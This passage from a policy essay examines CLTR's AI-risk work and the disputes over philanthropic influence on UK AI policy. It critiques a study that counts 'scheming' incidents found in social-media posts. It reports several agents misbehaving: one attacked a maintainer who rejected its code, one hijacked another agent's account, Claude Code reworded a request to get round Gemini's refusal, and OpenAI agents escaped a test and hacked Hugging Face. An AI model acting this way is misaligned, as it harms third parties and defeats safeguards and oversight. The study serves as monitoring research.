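In February 2026 CLTR turned to loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside human control and regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. On 2 February it announced a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" to detect warning signs in the real world. The next day it published a report on how the UK government could govern the risk.

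Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs published the method and results that spring in *Scheming in the wild* (2026). They searched for evidence of "scheming", which they defined as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI system's developers or users want. Most earlier evidence came from laboratory tests, where a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A contrived test may also show that a model can scheme without showing that it tends to, and laboratory tests cannot measure how often scheming happens in ordinary use.

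The researchers looked instead at conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X as screenshots or links. They collected 3,391,950 posts containing suitable keywords between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model removed the plainly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence out of nine; 895 posts scored five or more. After merging posts about the same event and removing experiments, the researchers counted 698 incidents.

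They then compared the first and last months:

| Measure | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

The other two rows help test the objection that people were simply posting more about AI going wrong. Incidents rose much faster than either kind of post, so more posting can't easily account for the whole increase. The rise was also far too large to be a chance fluctuation in the daily counts.

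That still doesn't show that AI systems had become more inclined to scheme. Nobody knows how many tasks people gave to AI agents each month. If use of agents grew fivefold, the number of incidents could have grown fivefold too, even if the agents' behavior hadn't changed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that greater use and better reporting may each explain part of the increase.

The 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a category that includes behaviour that was only covert or only contrary to what people wanted. Almost three-quarters of them (516) received the minimum score of five. The scoring rules say a five requires clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation more plausible than a mundane one, but it also covers cases where the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. Only 30 incidents scored seven or more, and none received a nine.

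The checks on the scoring were reasonable for a prototype, though small. Two experts scored 52 posts, which the researchers had picked to include examples of each behaviour they were looking for. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their joint score was 0.77. In the real data, only about one post in 200 passed the threshold. When genuine cases are that rare, even a low rate of false alarms can account for a large share of the posts that pass. A check on a random sample of the 895 posts would have been more informative.

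Screenshots are also easy to fake. The researchers told the model to mark down jokes, promotions and doubtful claims, but they accept that some false reports may remain. They compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report reactions to medicines and a sudden cluster of reports deserves a closer look even though no single one is certain. That seems a fair description of what the method can do.

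The individual cases are in some ways more persuasive than the total. In the one incident that scored eight, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh documented the episode, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not tell it to do anything like this. In another case, an agent that had lost access to the chat service Discord took over a second agent's account and kept posting. In a third, Google's Gemini refused to transcribe a video for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code then rewrote the request as help for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied.

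Other cases look more like accidents than covert plans. A Google coding agent misread an instruction to clear a cache and wiped a user's entire drive, including years of photographs. That harm was serious, but the researchers found no catastrophic incidents, and most of the damage they recorded was limited or reversible.

The study also extends CLTR's argument about incident reporting. In 2024 CLTR had asked the government to collect reports. By 2026 it thought that even compulsory reporting could be too slow, since the EU's AI Act gives companies between two and 15 days to report a serious incident and an emergency may require information within minutes. Its prototype relies on public posts, so it needs neither legal powers nor the cooperation of AI companies. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommended more investment in this kind of monitoring, which CLTR itself does.

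### The government's response on loss of control

On 20 February 2026, 17 days after CLTR published its report on governing loss of control, two parliamentary questions raised the subject. One asked whether the next National Risk Register, the public version of the government's risk assessment, would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government kept every risk under review and that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Chronic risks build slowly, whereas CLTR's emergency plans treat AI as a risk that could also require decisions within hours.

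The other question was about preparations across government. In an answer also recorded by Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, said that many experts took the possibility of losing control of AI seriously and that the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, was researching it. CLTR may have prompted these questions, but the only evidence is their timing, and loss of control was a common worry by then.

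The AI Security Institute paid for CLTR's scheming study, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents. The entry is an AI-generated summary and gives no amount, so the claim needs some caution. If it is right, a government body thought CLTR's approach to monitoring worth funding, which is a better sign of official interest than a minister's general statement of concern. It would also mean that Open Philanthropy can take only part of the credit for the study, perhaps for supporting CLTR as an organisation, and that CLTR has taken money from the government it advises.

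## The dispute over philanthropic influence on UK AI policy

Critics of effective altruism's influence on British AI policy have mostly targeted government advisers, AI companies and the billionaires behind the wider network. The main investigations do not name CLTR, and the harshest criticism appeared around the time of the Bletchley summit, months before Open Philanthropy's grant. Many of the objections also apply to CLTR, but only indirectly, because it shares donors with some of the people criticised.

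### From Sunak's advisers to the AI companies

In 2023 POLITICO reported on the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" over the AI plans of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. According to Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), POLITICO's story also raised concerns about the Alignment Research Center, a US group that was working with the government on the summit. The Byline Times article presented an investigation by The Citizens, a journalism non-profit, into the government team that later became the AI Safety Institute. Neither Byline Times nor The Citizens named CLTR.

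*Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by The Citizens, gives fuller findings, which do involve CLTR's funders. David Krueger, a researcher on the taskforce, had received $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy, $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $210,000 from two smaller funds. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" this money, but grants of that size to an academic usually pay for a research group. Another member, Paul Christiano, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it gave $30 million to his employer, OpenAI. He was also living with Open Philanthropy's executive director at the time. The Citizens documented these advisers' connections and funding, but did not show that these ties had led any of them to change a government decision.

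According to Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a separate POLITICO report that October described a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington. The report is easy to confuse with the Sunak story, but it is not evidence about Whitehall.

Academics were critical too. In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, Sanchez-Graells (2023) wrote that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, attacked the longtermist movement's institutions and their money, including $14 million that the charitable fund of the collapsed crypto exchange FTX had committed to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre had passed Tallinn's early grants on to CLTR, but the essay was aimed at the movement as a whole.

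The government's emphasis did change. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, admitted a shift towards "safety first" when the chair of a Lords committee pressed him, but insisted that the change was more in tone than in substance (UK Parliament published the exchange). The cause is harder to establish. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, a New Statesman report based on dozens of interviews, gives an account in which no think tank plays a part. In this account, Henry de Zoete, an adviser who joined Downing Street in 2022, heard that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had told the White House they did not fully understand their own models. He arranged the same briefing for the British government, and early in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive played Sunak a convincing deepfake of Sunak's voice.

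By 2026 British critics were more worried about the companies than about the philanthropists. Dunn, who mentions neither CLTR nor effective altruism, counted more than £476 million in government contracts for AI consultancy and 60 members of the House of Lords with a declarable interest in an AI company. In September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister who had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest" and mentioned neither CLTR nor Open Philanthropy. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, objected that British start-ups would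 have to compete against the man who was meant to champion them.

In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, repeated the older charge in the United States, accusing Open Philanthropy of using "propaganda money" to turn Americans against AI, Fortune (2025) reported. The article also included a statement defending Open Philanthropy's support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits.

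### Whether a few donors choose the risks

The first objection is about who decides which dangers receive expert attention. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argued that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and ideology. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) made a similar point about a tech elite with the power to shape public debate. Neither is specifically about CLTR, but its income fits the description. Tallinn supplied nearly four-fifths of its known dollar grants up to 2023, and Open Philanthropy will provide at least 70% of the money under the 2024 arrangement.

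Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical case but no majority of voters and no market behind them. Extreme risks fit that description well, since few people choose how to vote based on the chance of a pandemic in 2045. But much of the objection still applies, because somebody has to judge which unpopular causes deserve the money, and here that is mostly one couple and their staff. A better defence is that these donors were not alone in worrying about extreme risks. The Lords committee reached similar conclusions about the government's preparations.

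The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) says it is independent and non-partisan and gives the government "genuinely impartial thinking". Outsiders can't easily check that claim, so the form of the grant is better evidence. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* records the grant as general support, which means CLTR can drop a line of work without breaking the published terms. However, any grantee that hopes for a renewal has a reason not to displease the funder.

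These answers deal with steering, where a funder gets a grantee to do something it would not otherwise have done. They do much less to answer a complaint about selection, where a funder picks an organisation that already agrees with it and helps it grow. Suppose one think tank worries about losing control of AI and another about faulty algorithms in the benefits system. If a donor gives the first £4 million and never contacts it again, the donor has not compromised that think tank's independence, but ministers will still hear a good deal more about loss of control.

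Changes in CLTR's agenda are one test of whether funders steered it. The 2021 version of its EA Forum wiki entry lists AI, biosecurity and climate change as its focuses. An edit on 14 September 2023 removed climate change and described work on AI, biosecurity and risk management in general.

Open Philanthropy made its grant eleven months after that edit, so the grant cannot have caused the change. Any user can edit the wiki, so the entry may have been updated well after CLTR made its decision, but that would put the decision even further before the grant. CLTR was still asking the government to give climate more prominence in December 2022, which suggests, but does not prove, that it narrowed its agenda some time in the following nine months.

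CLTR may have dropped climate change to appeal to donors like Open Philanthropy, though there is no sign of this. Earlier funders could also have had an effect. Tallinn's first three grants were for general support and arrived while the wiki still listed climate change, which makes a direct instruction to drop it less likely. The Powoki Foundation's interests, synthetic biology and advanced AI, closely match the areas CLTR kept. The change also has innocent explanations. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI look much more urgent, and climate change is a poor fit for an organisation that looks for neglected problems.

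By August 2024 CLTR's two subject areas were the same two under which Open Philanthropy filed the grant. A donor that favoured like-minded groups might make such a grant, but so might any competent grantmaker, so the match doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy chose well. It would help to know what the donors decline to fund. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an EA Forum thread, one participant argued that a funder as dominant as Good Ventures should be open about the areas it refuses to fund, so that other donors can step in. The participant was discussing right-of-centre policy work, but the argument applies equally to British groups working on AI's present harms.

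### Present harms

The Citizens wanted the government to deal with biased algorithms, monopolies and election disinformation before "far-off" catastrophe. Orlowski (2023), in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, went further and dismissed the danger as science fiction funded by Moskovitz and other billionaires. He pointed out that the government's National AI Strategy of September 2021 had given existential risk three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages. He does not name CLTR, but its first big report, *Future Proof*, had come out only three months before the strategy. The report had not moved ministers quickly, whatever had moved them by 2023.

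Orlowski's version of the objection has become less convincing. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute looks like a shrewder bet "with each passing day", and credited the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Concern about extreme risks has also spread well beyond effective altruism. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the foreign affairs institute Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control.

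The Citizens' version is harder to dismiss, because ministers have limited time to address risks, even when all of them are real. Some of CLTR's work helps with both kinds of harm. A system for reporting AI incidents, for example, would record a faulty decision about someone's benefits as well as a dangerous failure in a power station. The 2023 wiki description of CLTR's interests also includes unethical uses of AI and effects on the economy and society, but its best-known recommendations are about disasters.

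Since Labour took office in 2024, campaigners on present harms and on extreme risks have both had to compete with the promise of growth for ministers' attention, so it is also doubtful that extreme risks have been the main competitor to present harms. According to Dunn, the cabinet embraced AI that November after Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, presented it as an answer to the government's problems. One minister later spoke of a "£45bn jackpot" for the public sector.

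### Experts inside government

Helping outside specialists into government posts is the least transparent part of CLTR's work, and the part most similar to what POLITICO criticised in Washington. The wiki entry that mentions these placements does not identify the experts, their departments or who pays their salaries.

The worry is that an official may receive what looks like neutral advice from a colleague whose post exists because an outside group wanted a particular policy. The same concern applies to other organisations, often with clearer commercial interests. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* revealed that the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the technology firm Faculty all placed staff in the department that develops AI policy. *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services*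 (Dunton, 2026) reports that Meta is paying $1 million for a year of "AI fellows" in Whitehall.

Whitehall needs outside expertise on AI. A lobbyist for a large technology company, speaking to Dunn, guessed that about 30 parliamentarians had any real understanding of AI, and former officials described departments with very little technical knowledge. Berger says one benefit of philanthropic support for experts is that regulators may later hire them. But if most of the available experts come through institutions with the same few funders, the government may think it is getting several opinions when it is getting one. GovAI, a research centre, lists Jess Whittlestone as an affiliate and as CLTR's head of AI policy. She also co-wrote *Future Proof* with ten others. GovAI reports that alumni of its programmes have gone on to the AI Security Institute.

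CLTR presents itself as an adviser, and much of its work is advice, but its 34 proposals for an AI bill, published during a party conference, were lobbying in the ordinary sense. Angus Mercer had the background for this, having worked in the senior management of a London public affairs consultancy before joining the civil service, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Angus Mercer*. Such lobbying is not improper, but it matters whether people can see it. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for help with his speech (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026)), so listeners could discount his words if they wished. People can do the same with a placed expert's advice only if the placement is public. CLTR could largely answer this objection by publishing a list of hosts,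 dates and salaries.

### The donors' stakes in AI companies

Open Philanthropy states that Moskovitz and Tuna finance most of the grants and cover its running costs. Its *Dustin Moskovitz* lists him as a board member. The couple also hold two of the three board seats at Good Ventures, the foundation that awards many of the grants, according to its *Governance*. Any financial interest they have in AI is therefore relevant to the grants.

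Their known ties to AI companies vary considerably. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog, reports in its profile *Good Ventures LLC* that Good Ventures includes a for-profit investment firm, which led a $15 million investment in the AI company Vicarious in 2012. The firm donates its net earnings to the foundation, so any profit would have paid for more grants. Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI when it was a non-profit. The most important tie is to Anthropic, which named Moskovitz as an investor and Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor when it announced its first big funding round, worth $124 million, in May 2021. Tallinn made his first grant to CLTR in the first half of 2021, so this objection applies to CLTR's early funding at least as much as to the 2024 grant.

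Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates a grant to disclose relevant family, friends, former employers and financial interests at least once a year. The legal team can then bring in an independent reviewer or remove the person from the investigation. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list. Staff disclosures are internal, and neither the policy's public summary nor the CLTR grant page mentions what the main donors own. The policy guards against employees favouring friends but does not address the critics' main concern.

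The evidence is mildly against the idea that the donors' investments led CLTR to go easy on Anthropic. The reporting duties and emergency powers CLTR proposed would cover Anthropic as well as its competitors, and its 2026 study of scheming publicised a case in which Anthropic's Claude Code misled another company's model. The Citizens had a subtler theory, that big companies talk up catastrophe to win rules that keep smaller rivals out. Licensing, which CLTR and the Alan Turing Institute asked ministers to explore in 2023, could have had that effect, but emergency powers are much less likely to. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk recorded that CLTR also wrote a joint response with OpenAI and two research centres to the government's review of computing capacity. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that subject, but the response was public and carried OpenAI's name.

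The conflict may become harder to manage. In September 2026 Berger expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public as planned, and Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the market value of the companies being scrutinised. Responding to a similar suggestion, Berger said that his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that its potential donors at Anthropic were individuals. That is a fair point about who would control the money, but those individuals would still have more to give when Anthropic's shares rose, and CLTR advises the government on how tightly to regulate the company.
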